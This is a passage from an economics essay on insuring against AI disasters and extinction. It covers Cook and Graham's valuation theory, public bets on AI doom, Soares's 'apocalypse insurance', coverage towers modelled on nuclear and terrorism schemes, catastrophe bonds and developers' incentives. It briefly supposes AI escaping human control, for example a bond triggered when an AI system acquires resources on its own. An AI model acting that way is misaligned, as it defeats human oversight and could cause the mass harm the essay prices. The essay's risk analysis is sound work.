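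Cook and Graham connect the result to whether the person would pay more to keep the thing if they were richer. If so, a risk-averse person who can insure at a fair price will choose less than full compensation. They thought most irreplaceable things were like this and could think of no clear example of the opposite. A few years earlier, Arrow (1973), in *Optimal Insurance and Generalized Deductibles*, had derived a related rule, under which the best policy keeps the usefulness of an extra dollar from rising above a certain level in any state. Under both theories, insurance should pay out where money would do the most good, which may not be where people are worst off.

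In the extreme case, money has no use at all in the bad state. Utility there is some constant D, whatever the person's wealth. If they have W and buy a payout of I dollars at a price of q per dollar, and pay only in the good state, their expected utility is

(1 − p)U₁(W − qI) + pD

The payout I appears only in the first term, where each dollar of cover lowers expected utility by q(1 − p)U₁′. The best payout is therefore zero at any price above zero, even a price far below the fair one. This holds whether the probability is 1% or 50%, and whether or not the insurer is certain to pay.

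### Removing the heirs

A retiree with no family and no interest in leaving money to charity is close to this extreme case. Life insurance would pay out when she could no longer use the money. An annuity suits her better, because she hands over savings now and receives an income for as long as she lives. If 100 retirees each put in $10,000 and two die within the year, the 98 survivors get about $10,204 each before interest, because they share the $20,000 that the two who died no longer need.

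*Life cycle insurance, bequest motives and annuity loads* (2023) compares buying an annuity to selling life insurance, since the buyer's estate gives up money when the buyer dies. This is the negative cover in the table. Menahem Yaari concluded in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965) that people who don't want to leave anything behind should put all their savings into annuities. His proof needed strong assumptions, including fair prices and no uncertainty except the date of death. Davidoff, Brown and Diamond (2003) showed that much weaker assumptions are enough when markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible outcome. The annuity then only has to pay survivors more, after costs, than a comparable ordinary investment would.

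Parents buy life insurance because they expect their children to be alive to spend the payout. Extinction would leave no children, and no charities, creditors or state to take an unclaimed estate. Everyone would be in the retiree's position, with no one to benefit from a payout.

But an annuity would not work for the whole world either. The retirees' extra $204 depended on some of them dying while others lived. With extinction, either everybody dies or nobody does, so there would be no survivors to share the money left by the dead. At any positive price, everyone would want to sell insurance against extinction, since they would never have to pay a claim, and for the same reason nobody should want to buy it.

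A disaster can also fail the second test without killing everyone. If people survived a loss of control over AI but had no working markets, a bank transfer would be worthless to them, though stored food and medicine would still help. Refuges that kept some people alive would also leave somebody to help, but the disaster would then not be an extinction. In any disaster with survivors, the value of a payout depends on what it could buy afterwards.

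### Why people protect what they do not insure

People may care a great deal about extinction even if they have no demand for insurance against it. Cook and Graham give the example of a household deciding how much life insurance to buy on each member. They argue that it would want cover equal to the person's net financial contribution plus funeral costs. For a young child that figure is negative, yet parents will spend a great deal to keep the child safe.

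Cook and Graham distinguish two ways of valuing something irreplaceable. The ransom is the most a person would pay to avoid losing it for certain. The compensation is the least they would accept to lose it for certain. Suppose a person with $1 million risks losing their sense of smell. Their utility is the square root of their wealth, or 1,000, and the loss would lower it by 100 at any level of wealth.

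The ransom is $190,000, because the square root of the remaining $810,000 is 900, the same utility they would have with $1 million and no sense of smell. The compensation is $210,000, because the square root of $1.21 million is 1,100, and subtracting 100 for the lost sense of smell leaves their original 1,000. The best amount of insurance is zero, since the loss costs them no money and leaves an extra dollar as useful as before.

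For small changes in the probability, the right value lies between the ransom and the compensation. Cook and Graham derive it as

V = B − G + [U₁(G) − U₀(B)]/U₁′(G)

where B and G are now the person's wealth after buying the best amount of fair insurance. In this example, B and G are both $1 million. The utility lost is 100 and an extra dollar adds 1/2,000, so V is $200,000. Cutting the chance of the loss by one percentage point is worth about $2,000 to this person. A public health programme that did this for 10,000 similar people would be worth about $20 million, although none of them would have spent a cent on insurance. Cook and Graham recommend adding up the benefits to individuals in this way for collective protection such as policing, road design and medical research.

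A person's own death is harder to value this way. The ransom can't exceed their wealth, and the compensation may be infinite if they have no dependants, because they wouldn't be alive to use it. Economists therefore use the value of a statistical life instead.

The theory also assumes that people can move money between the two states at fair prices. Cook and Graham borrow an example from the economist Richard Zeckhauser, in which a town without fire insurance pays $12,000 a year for a fire engine that prevents one $10,000 fire a year. If the residents could pool their losses, the engine would be worth only $10,000 a year to them. Cook and Graham note that fair pooling needs a large group of insurers whose total wealth is the same whether or not the loss occurs. There would be no such group if humanity went extinct.

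This assumption can produce odd results. In one of Cook and Graham's examples, a person whose utility rises in a straight line with wealth bets everything on the good state at fair odds. Lowering the risk is then worth nothing to them, because a better chance of winning comes with a smaller prize. Humanity as a whole can't make that bet because no one outside it can take the other side, so the result gives no reason to value humanity's survival at zero.

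### Bets in which the sceptic pays first

If money is useless after extinction, perhaps it could be paid beforehand. Bryan Caplan, an economist who thinks AI won't end the world, made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that it could. Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before January 1, 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans still live on the Earth's surface on that date.

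Paying the pessimist up front solves the problem of collecting the winnings, but it does not move any money into the bad state. Yudkowsky got to spend $100 earlier, and Caplan in effect bought a claim that pays only if the world survives, with someone to pay him and something to buy. Caplan remarked that he would have taken the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect in any of those cases.

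Doubling $100 in 13 years is a return of about 5.5% a year after inflation, and Caplan called the arrangement mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below that. Scott Sumner, another economist, asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan, since a mortgage wouldn't be repaid if the world ended either. Apart from the publicity, it doesn't differ much. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 4% real interest should do that instead, however likely they think doom is. We can therefore infer little from the bet's terms about how likely either man thinks doom is. Yudkowsky said as much, explaining that he had partly been joking about using Caplan's perfect betting record to save the world.

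Later bets offered the sceptic better terms. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) announced that he had paid $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe him $500 in real terms if the world survives to the same date in 2030. Doubling the money in under four years is a return of more than 18% a year. Colbourn had made a much larger bet in 2024 with Vasco Grilo, who described it in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*. Grilo paid €10,000, and Colbourn or his heirs must transfer €20,000, adjusted for inflation, if any of them are alive at the end of 2027. Grilo put the annual risk of human extinction at one in 10 million. Colbourn thought there was roughly a 50% chance that he would never have to pay, so his expected repayment equalled the €10,000 he received.

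Critics of Colbourn's bet told him he would do better to borrow from a bank. He answered that banks would not lend to him without a stable income, and that a public bet would show how seriously he took the danger. Guaranteeing repayment was a harder problem. Colbourn considered pledging his house but had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. Putting money in escrow would have protected the sceptic, but a pessimist who locks up €20,000 to receive €10,000 has less to spend before the catastrophe he expects.

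Grilo sent the €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. Colbourn argued that the money would do more good there in 2024 than almost twice as much would do at the end of 2027. The bet therefore paid for self-protection, because the campaign could make extinction at least slightly less likely, which no payout after the event could do.

Caplan, by contrast, says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, and that pessimists would do so if they took their own view seriously. His argument is reasonable for someone who is nearly certain of doom by a particular date, but much weaker for someone who puts the chance at 20%. On the terms of the 2017 bet, that person would get $100 and repay $160 on average. Even an 80% pessimist might prefer to spend their remaining time trying to prevent the disaster, and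 would need a good reputation and credit if they succeeded.

### Charging developers in advance

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, also starts from the fact that nobody can pay after extinction. In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, he argues that a saner world would require AI developers to buy "apocalypse insurance", priced according to how recklessly they behave. Ordinary liability insurance would not work, because an insurer could sell extinction cover very cheaply, knowing that it would never pay. Soares would instead have developers immediately pay everyone they endanger, in return for being allowed to take the risk. He compares them to aircraft operators, who impose a tiny risk on the people they fly over and could in principle owe them a tiny payment.

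The sum can be calculated from a probability of death and a value of a statistical life. *The value of a statistical life* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2019) puts the American figure at about $10 million. At that value, a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a world population of 8.2 billion in July 2026, so the total is $820 trillion. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) forecasts world output of about $126 trillion for the year, so developers would owe six and a half years of world output. The US Department of Transportation now uses $14.2 million per life, which would raise the bill to more than nine years of output.

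But most people are much poorer than Americans and have less to spend on safety. A common approximation is that the value of a statistical life is proportional to income. In 2017, $10 million was about 167 times US output per person (roughly $60,000). World output per person is now about $15,400, so the same multiple gives an average value of about $2.6 million. A 1% risk then costs about $26,000 per person and $210 trillion in total, or 1.7 years of world output. The table gives both sums for two other probabilities people have put on extinction from AI.

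| Value of a statistical life | 0.38% risk | 1% risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million for everyone | $312 trillion (2.5 years of output) | $820 trillion (6.5 years) | $8,200 trillion (65 years) |
| In proportion to income | $80 trillion (0.6 years) | $210 trillion (1.7 years) | $2,100 trillion (17 years) |

These figures are rough. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, found only 26 studies from the 172 countries that had counted as low- or middle-income at some point in the previous 20 years, so the values for most of the world's people are extrapolations. Kniesner and Viscusi define the value of a statistical life as a local rate of exchange, so it applies to small changes in risk. A 1% chance of death is 100 times larger than the one-in-10,000 risks that economists often use as an illustration, and people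 usually want more than 100 times as much money to accept it. The income adjustment also raises a question of fairness, because for the same 1% risk, a person with $60,000 a year would get $100,000 and a person with $1,000 a year would get less than $1,700.

No AI company could pay any of these totals from its own funds. But a payment from some people to others doesn't make the world as a whole poorer, so comparing it with one year's output doesn't settle whether the risk is worth taking. That depends on whether AI would create enough wealth to compensate everyone. An extra 10% of today's world output for 17 years would come to about $210 trillion, ignoring interest. Gains large enough to cover the compensation are imaginable if AI is as powerful as its developers expect, at least at the lower probabilities.

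Soares allows for this by suggesting that developers could pay partly with a share of the value they later create. One commenter on the essay objected that a company planning to keep 10% of the universe for itself and give humanity 90% could offer 91% instead, call the difference its premium, and carry on as before. The fault in such a payment is that the company pays with something it doesn't have, out of a division it chose itself. Paying later, and only if people survive, is not the problem, since that is when money is useful.

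### Consent, risk tolerance and probability

Soares presents his scheme as a voluntary trade, so everyone exposed to the risk has to accept the price. Some people may not accept any amount. One commenter would take a 16% chance of death for $1 million today but would refuse it for any sum if they already had $50 million. That refusal is not irrational. If we set the utility of death at zero and suppose that unlimited money would make a rich person's life 10% better, no payment can make up for a risk above about 9%. Cook and Graham allow for this case, in which the required compensation is infinite. As the commenter pointed out, a single person like this could block the trade.

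The usual way around a veto is for a government or court to set the price, as they do for other dangers that people cannot escape. But then the payment no longer shows that anyone agreed to the risk. Commenters disagreed about whether libertarian principles require a payment at all. One cited the economist Murray Rothbard, who held that a threat must be immediate and direct before anyone may use force against it. Another thought that force can be justified before any harm is done, for example if a neighbour sets up dynamite and a fuse on his own land beside your house and insists that he only likes the look of it. The dynamite comparison suits a developer that believes its next model might kill everyone, but it is a poor one when the risk is remote and disputed.

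Disagreement about the probability is a more serious obstacle in practice. The 0.38% in the table is a forecast for the period up to 2100 that a commenter attributes to superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The 10% comes from Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), which reports that an Anthropic researcher put the odds of extinction above that level. The bill is 26 times larger at the higher figure. Soares suggests using large prediction markets to find the probability. Traders in these markets buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event occurs. But a contract that pays on extinction is worthless to its holder, for the same reason as an insurance policy, so its price would be too low. Prepayment avoids this problem only by turning the contract into a loan, whose price depends on interest rates and on whether the borrower will repay.

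The method of calculating the charge matters as much as the probability. The commenter who raised the loophole valued the world at 20 years of output, left out the value of people's lives, and spread a 0.38% risk over 77 annual payments. That comes to about $100 billion a year, which the largest technology companies could together afford. Counting each life at $10 million raises the charge to about $4 trillion a year, with the same risk and schedule. The commenter also worried that a charge high enough to stop AI development would rule out a project with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of creating a perfect one.

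Soares agreed that the scheme was underspecified and said he had not meant it as a workable policy. He doubts that the world could run such a scheme, and instead favours a shutdown of advanced AI development enforced by states. He claimed that imposing a risk on others without being able to pay for it is a kind of theft, and that if the victims would all die, they have to be paid beforehand. The claim about timing follows from Cook and Graham's theory. The claim about theft is a moral one, and the objections about price do not refute it, because a developer may owe something even if nobody can calculate how much.

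### A price for imposing risk

One commenter correctly objected that a payment in advance isn't insurance. An insurer pays customers who have suffered a loss. Under Soares's scheme, everyone gets the same money whether or not the loss occurs, and the money is useless if it does. The payment is more like the extra wages a roofer earns for dangerous work. Those wages compensate the roofer for the risk, but the family still needs life insurance in case of a fatal fall.

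Like the warehouse owner's premium, such a price can encourage precautions if it falls when the risk does. If better testing lowered the risk from 1% to 0.9%, the developer would save $21 trillion at the income-adjusted values, so almost any test would be worth its cost. A flat charge gives no such reward once the developer has decided to go ahead, so even a charge large enough to pay everyone alive $26,000 could leave them in as much danger as before.

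## Arranging cover for AI disasters that people survive

People who survive an AI disaster can spend an insurance payout, and someone outside the disaster may be able to pay it. But one insurer will rarely take on a loss of several billion dollars alone, so buyers of very large cover arrange it in layers.

Suppose a developer plans for losses of up to $1 billion. It covers the first $10 million itself, buys the next $90 million of cover from one insurer and the remaining $900 million from a group of others. After a $300 million loss, the developer pays $10 million, the first insurer $90 million and the group $200 million. Insurers call this stack a coverage tower, and the loss at which a layer begins to apply is its attachment point. Upper layers usually cost less per dollar of cover because fewer losses reach them. Layering also lets each payer take the part it can handle best. An insurer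 has the staff to settle thousands of small claims, for example, while a government can raise far more money than any company.

Trout and colleagues propose layered cover for AI catastrophes. Ordinary insurers would pay first, and most of the rest would come from a mutual owned by AI developers, from catastrophe bonds and from governments.

Many of the people behind this proposal would gain from a larger market for AI insurance. Cristian Trout, its corresponding author, and three co-authors work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that offers such insurance. Others work for the insurers QBE and Generali or the brokers Aon and Tysers. Anthropic and OpenAI, which would be customers, each employ one contributor. Only Trout necessarily endorses everything in the report.

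### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

The main precedent is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 to cover the public's claims after a nuclear accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* lists the current coverage amounts.

The first layer is private insurance. The owner of each reactor site buys $500 million of liability cover from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of US insurers and reinsurers. In 2025 the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million. According to American Nuclear Insurers, the $500 million is a lifetime limit for the site, so claims from one accident reduce the cover left for the next.

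If claims exceed $500 million, the second layer begins, and the owners of all the reactors in the scheme share the excess. Each owes up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion in total for 95 reactors. Trout and colleagues give about $13 billion, an outdated figure from a 2021 report. The owners pay only after an accident, in annual instalments, as the American Nuclear Society explains. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls the layer "self-insurance", in the business sense of retaining the risk.

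If a court finds that claims may exceed both layers, the owners can owe a further 5%, or about $7.9 million per reactor. This brings the total to a little over $16 billion.

If the industry's money runs out, Congress is committed only to determining whether more disaster relief is necessary. It has not promised any amount, although descriptions of the system often put the government in the third layer. The Act also caps the owners' liability, so victims could not sue them for the rest.

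The system's best-known test was the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when the first layer was $140 million. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated and repaid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They eventually spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The early payments are good evidence that the first layer can pay quickly, but the accident used only half of that layer, and the second layer remains untested.

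Price-Anderson also makes clear which policy pays. Other US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so an insurer won't unexpectedly face radiation claims from thousands of nearby homes and businesses after a meltdown. Insurers can't be as sure about AI, because most of their exposure is in policies that don't mention it.

### A mutual owned by AI developers

An AI insurance tower could start with a layer similar to the $500 million nuclear one. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300 million, more than half that amount, and Trout and colleagues think cover could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. This layer would pay claims as they arise, up to the policy limit. It would fail if the policy wording excluded the event or too many customers claimed at once.

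The second layer is harder to copy. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, based on research he finished before joining AIUC, Trout (2026) proposes that AI developers form a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. Members would pay premiums according to their risk and level of activity. Nuclear companies already have a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Regulators require at least $1.06 billion of cover at each reactor site for stabilising and cleaning up after an accident, and only this mutual provides it.

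Trout expects that without a mutual, the largest developers would insure themselves through captives, and smaller ones would go without cover or pay very high prices. A captive owned by one company has only that company's money behind it, whereas a mutual can draw on the whole industry and no single member controls its board. If developers refused to form a mutual, Trout suggests that the government could make cover compulsory and more or less force insurers to supply it through a joint company. He thinks premiums would then be higher and relations with developers more hostile.

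A mutual for AI developers would have very few members. If five companies had to supply the $15 billion that the owners of 95 reactors share, each would owe $3 billion. Pooling would also reduce risk less. If members' losses were independent, the standard deviation of the average loss would be about 10% of a single member's with 95 members and 45% with five. If the five developers' losses had a pairwise correlation of 0.3, the 45% would rise to 66%.

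The mutual would also have to choose when to collect the money. If it collected $1 billion a year from its members, it would need 15 years to build a $15 billion fund, ignoring interest and claims. If it billed them after a disaster, as the nuclear scheme does, they would have to be solvent then. A nuclear accident leaves most other owners with working power stations and customers who still need electricity. An AI disaster could drive customers and investors away from every developer at once, and the company that caused it might already be bankrupt.

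Businesses that use AI could form mutuals too. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, think this is plausible in industries whose members use AI in similar ways. Hospitals, for instance, could share their ordinary AI losses and buy outside cover for larger ones. But if most of them used the same model, one failure could produce claims from nearly every member, and the mutual would depend on its outside insurer.

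### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond avoids the risk that the payer goes bankrupt, because investors hand over the money before any disaster happens. Insurers have used these bonds since the 1990s to pass on the risk of natural disasters. *Modelling and valuation of catastrophe bonds across multiple regions* (2025) counts 93 such bonds and related deals in 2024. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a version for AI. Gabriel Weil co-wrote that article and contributed to the report by Trout and colleagues.

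The developer first sets up a separate legal entity called a special purpose vehicle. Investors buy the bond, and the vehicle keeps their cash in safe assets as collateral. Each year the developer pays the investors a fee called the coupon, which serves as the insurance premium. If a defined event called the trigger occurs, the vehicle releases some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage, and the investors lose that money. If the bond's term ends without a trigger, the investors get their cash back.

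The article assumes an annual expected loss of 2% of the collateral. Investors want that 2% plus a margin of 8–12%, so the coupon is 10–14%, or five to seven times the fair premium. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support roughly $350 million to $500 million of collateral. A nuclear site with one reactor pays about $1.1 million a year for $500 million of cover. At the proposed coupons, the same amount of AI cover would cost $50 million to $70 million a year.

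The article suggests that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, helped by regulation and wider participation. However, investors may be hard to attract because an AI disaster would probably also lower the value of their technology shares. The article suggests they could bet against those shares as well. That would protect the individual investor, but whoever took the other side of the bet would bear the loss.

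An AI catastrophe bond is most likely to fail because of its trigger, the condition that makes it pay out. A bond that pays only after a court awards damages would match the actual loss closely, but victims might wait years for payment. A bond could instead pay when an AI system gains access to more than a set amount of resources on its own. Investors and victims would know quickly whether this had happened, but it might cause no harm, and a different kind of disaster might not trigger payment. Similarly, a provider may suffer an outage or withdraw a model without causing insured losses of a matching size. Insurers call this mismatch between trigger and loss "basis risk". A third option is to pay when AI losses across the whole industry pass a threshold, which avoids arguments about which company was responsible. Leung and colleagues think AI bonds have not appeared because nobody has found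 an accepted trigger.

Supporters also hope the bonds would reveal how likely investors think a catastrophe is. If investors demanded a higher coupon from one developer than from another, the public would learn which developer investors trusted less. AI Frontiers considers even a failed sale informative, since it could mean that the risk is greater than developers or regulators had assumed.

But the coupon combines the expected loss with the investors' margin. At a 12% coupon, a margin of twice the expected loss implies an expected loss of 4% a year, and a margin of five times implies 2%. Both margins are within the historical range for catastrophe bonds. If investors were so unsure about AI that they wanted a margin of eleven times the expected loss, the same coupon would imply only 1%. A failed sale could mean either that investors thought the risk was high or that they did not know how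 to assess it.

Trout and colleagues think that outsiders know too little for a bond's price to be a good guide to the risk. Developers understand their own models far better than investors do, and somebody still has to make a costly assessment of the risk before a bond is issued, as a specialist modelling firm usually does for natural disasters. AI Frontiers proposes to close the gap with independent audits and an index of each developer's safety practices. These would help, but investors would then rely largely on the auditors' judgement, so the price would add less information. For now, bond prices would probably be more useful for comparing developers than for estimating the probability of a disaster.

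A payout from a bond triggered by extinction could never help anyone. The bond's price also would not reflect the probability of extinction, because investors would lose only money they could no longer spend.

### What happened to terrorism insurance

Before September 2001, standard commercial policies in the United States covered terrorism (Hemenway 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*). Insurers had not charged for the risk of an attack on that scale. After $32.5 billion in losses, by Trout's figures, they restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Banks often required borrowers to have such cover, so major construction projects stopped.

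Congress responded in late 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Commercial property and casualty insurers must offer terrorism cover, though customers don't have to buy it, and the Treasury pays part of the losses from an attack (InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026)). Under the current rules, each insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its annual premiums in the lines the Act covers. The Treasury then pays 80% of the rest if the industry's total losses exceed $200 million. Neither insurers nor the Treasury have to pay for insured losses above $100 billion in a year.

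This kind of backstop can fail if politicians let it expire. The programme lapsed briefly in December 2014, and exclusions that insurers had already filed with state regulators took effect automatically, according to *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*, from Senator Crapo's office. It is due to expire again at the end of 2027. Both chambers of Congress have voted for a seven-year extension, but their bills still set different thresholds in late September 2026, according to *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution* (Rosanes, 2026).

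A backstop can also fail if it was designed for a different kind of disaster. Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* asks whether a programme designed for physical attacks would work for a catastrophic cyberattack. The programme would not cover an AI accident that wasn't caused by terrorists.

Trout and colleagues use this history to argue for arranging AI cover before a disaster. Their worst case includes a sudden withdrawal of cover like the one in 2001. In that scenario, $100 billion of direct damage leads to several trillion dollars of lost output, at least 20 times the direct damage. For the September 11 attacks, they put the deaths and property damage at about $56 billion in today's money and the total cost at about $150 billion, or 2.7 times as much. They point to extreme cyberattack scenarios in which output losses reach the trillions, and to an economy that now depends heavily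 on investment in AI. These are reasons to take the estimate seriously as a worst case, but not to expect losses on that scale.

Better insurance would prevent only part of the lost output. Trout and colleagues attribute most of the cost of September 11 to changes in behavior caused by fear, and say that the withdrawal of insurance added to the harm. A backstop that kept AI projects insured could not restore frightened customers' trust in AI.

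Governments sometimes act before a disaster. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act 22 years before Three Mile Island because companies would not invest in nuclear power without a limit on their losses. AI companies are investing heavily without a government backstop, so governments have less reason to hurry. Leung and colleagues expect an AI backstop to come last among the arrangements they compare, because no large shared loss has yet forced governments and insurers to agree on one. They expect insurers to first set separate limits on shared losses or exclude failures at model providers. If they are right, businesses will lose cover for the largest AI losses well before a government replaces it.

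### Three losses, one tower

Suppose the AI industry copies the nuclear amounts. Insurers pay the first $500 million and developers share the next $15.75 billion, including the 5% surcharge. A catastrophe bond covers the next $500 million, and the government promises to pay the rest until the total reaches $100 billion, the ceiling in the terrorism programme. The table shows who would pay for three losses if everyone kept their promises.

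| Payer | $1 billion loss | $50 billion loss | $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Developers | $0.5 billion | $15.75 billion | $15.75 billion |
| Bond investors | $0 | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Government | $0 | $33.25 billion | $83.25 billion |
| Nobody | $0 | $0 | $900 billion |
| Nobody, if the government promises nothing | $0 | $33.25 billion | $983.25 billion |

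Private payers could easily cover the $1 billion loss. They could also cover a loss as large as that from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which Trout says cost about $10 billion worldwide.

In a disaster with $50 billion in losses, victims would depend on the government for two-thirds of their compensation. If the government had promised nothing and a court divided the remaining money in proportion to losses, a business that lost $300,000 would receive about $100,000. But the court might give some claims priority. Under Price-Anderson, once payouts exceed 15% of the available money, a federal court has to approve a plan that sets those priorities. An AI scheme would need a similar rule, or the first people to file could take everything.

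The developers' layer is also the least certain. If two of the five went bankrupt and the others paid only their own shares, the layer would shrink from $15.75 billion to $9.45 billion. Without a government promise, the unpaid part of a $50 billion loss would rise to nearly $40 billion.

After a $1 trillion loss, the business that lost $300,000 would receive only about $5,000 from the private layers, or $30,000 if the government kept its promise. Congress could vote to pay more, since US output is roughly $30 trillion a year and the government borrowed several trillion dollars for relief during the COVID-19 pandemic. But a business could not count on that when deciding how much cover to buy, and victims in other countries might get nothing from an American scheme.

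The table leaves out many losses. A worker who lost a job in the recession after an AI disaster would usually have no insurance policy to claim on and no developer to sue. Most of the several trillion dollars of output lost in the worst case would consist of losses like this.

### Who should pay for the backstop

The government's promise to pay part of the $50 billion loss is valuable to the companies it protects, even in years without a disaster. If the annual chance of such a loss is 1%, the fair premium for the government's $33.25 billion share is about $330 million a year. If the government charged nothing, it would be subsidizing the industry by that amount.

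Supporters of the terrorism programme say that it has kept insurance available at little public expense. In *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance*, the Real Estate Roundtable says that the programme has supported the economy at minimal cost to taxpayers, and that the government must recover some of what it pays. The group lobbies for the property industry, which needs the cover to borrow. There has also been no attack on the scale of September 11 since the programme began, so its low cost so far is weak evidence of what it would cost after a catastrophe.

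Trout and colleagues favour a backstop for AI but call the terrorism programme a straight subsidy. They cite a 2011 study by the economists Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky as evidence that it has created moral hazard. They prefer the Price-Anderson system for nuclear accidents because the industry pays large sums before the government does, and they say it has earned the government a modest net revenue. But Price-Anderson also contains a subsidy, since its cap on liability leaves victims or taxpayers with the cost of the worst accidents. Leung and colleagues rate moral hazard as higher for a government backstop than for any other arrangement they consider, and would require companies to bear a share of the losses.

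Refusing to create a backstop would not remove the subsidy entirely. Trout and colleagues argue that governments can't credibly commit to letting essential industries fail or leaving disaster victims without help, so companies already benefit from an unwritten promise of rescue. A written promise would let the government demand premiums and security measures in return. This is a good argument for charging for the promise, but not for enlarging it, because companies that now think a rescue is merely possible might take more risk if the law guaranteed one.

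The charge would be hard to set, because the fair premium for the government's share would be about $33 million if the annual chance of the $50 billion loss were 0.1%, but $1.7 billion if it were 5%. Even charging the lower figure would improve on the terrorism programme, which charges insurers no premium in advance.

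## Checking whether insurance makes AI developers more careful

Layers of insurance determine who pays after an AI disaster. They make a disaster less likely only if they lead the developers who buy them to take more care. Insurance can strengthen or weaken the incentive to prevent a loss, and AI developers have too weak an incentive even without insurance.

### Too little care before any insurance

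Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance this year of causing a $100 trillion loss, about four-fifths of a year's world output. A precaution that halves that chance is worth $500 billion to society (0.5% of $100 trillion). But the developer's owners can lose only the $1 trillion the company is worth, so the precaution is worth $5 billion to them. If it costs $20 billion, they will turn it down and society will miss a net gain of $480 billion.

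A company in this position is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the damages a court might award, so the threat of a lawsuit does not fully deter it. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million per statistical life, the loss is $10 trillion, ten times what this developer is worth, so its owners would lose no more money if the system killed a second million.

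Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expected this to be the industry's main problem but concluded, to his surprise, that it isn't. He takes $20 billion as the most liability cover any company can buy, and asks which developers could not pay a judgment of that size. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it easily. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have needed more money from their investors. His figures are from early 2025, and the leading developers' valuations have risen since. But the gap in the example above comes entirely from losses larger than the company is worth, so a $20 billion test cannot detect it. Trout's conclusion therefore holds only for disasters that insurers could pay for.

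He is more persuasive on the other pressures. Competition for market share rewards safety improvements that customers notice, such as a chatbot inventing fewer answers. But customers don't notice protection against a disaster that has never happened, and a developer that spends months on it could lose its lead. A start-up that is burning through its investors' money may be more likely to fail because it fell behind than because of an accident. The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric found that companies that mainly fear bankruptcy from low profits take even less care than the judgment-proof model predicts.

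Safety research has large upfront costs, and rivals can copy the results. The industry also shares a reputation, as nuclear operators found after Three Mile Island, so each developer benefits from its rivals' care even if it takes none itself. A developer that expects a government rescue also has less to lose from a disaster. Trout points out that the last two pressures partly exclude each other, since a disaster that turns the public against AI is less likely to end in a bailout.

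As evidence of neglect, he cites reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team for controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which about 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This evidence suggests that developers spend too little on preventing catastrophes, but it doesn't show how much spending would be enough.

### What insurance adds

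The effects of insurance are easier to see with a smaller developer. Suppose a start-up worth $2 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $20 billion loss, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution is worth $100 million to society but only $10 million to the start-up.

Now suppose the start-up has full cover. If the insurer charges the same premium whatever the start-up does, the start-up gains nothing from taking the precaution, which is moral hazard. If the insurer can see the precaution and charges the fair premium, taking it cuts the premium from $200 million to $100 million. The precaution is then worth $100 million to the start-up, the same as it is worth to society.

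| Value of halving a 1% risk | Start-up worth $2 billion, $20 billion loss | Developer worth $1 trillion, $100 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| To the developer, without insurance | $10 million | $5 billion |
| To the developer, with $20 billion of cover at a flat premium | $0 | $5 billion |
| To the developer, with $20 billion of cover priced to the risk | $100 million | $5.1 billion |
| To society | $100 million | $500 billion |

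The start-up would not buy this cover voluntarily. Its own expected loss is only $20 million, so it would be paying $200 million mostly to protect other people. A government would have to make the insurance compulsory.

Insurance cover of $20 billion barely changes the larger developer's incentive to take the precaution. It creates no moral hazard, because the owners still lose their $1 trillion in a disaster. But even a perfectly priced premium adds only $100 million to the value of the precaution. An insurer could influence this company only by inspecting it, setting conditions or refusing to cover it. If the law required cover, a refusal would stop the developer from operating.

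The insurer's loss is also capped. It loses $20 billion whether the disaster costs $20 billion or $100 trillion, so it has no financial reason to give special attention to the largest disasters. Trout answers that precautions against large but survivable disasters should also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two have the same causes.

### The case for a narrow mandate

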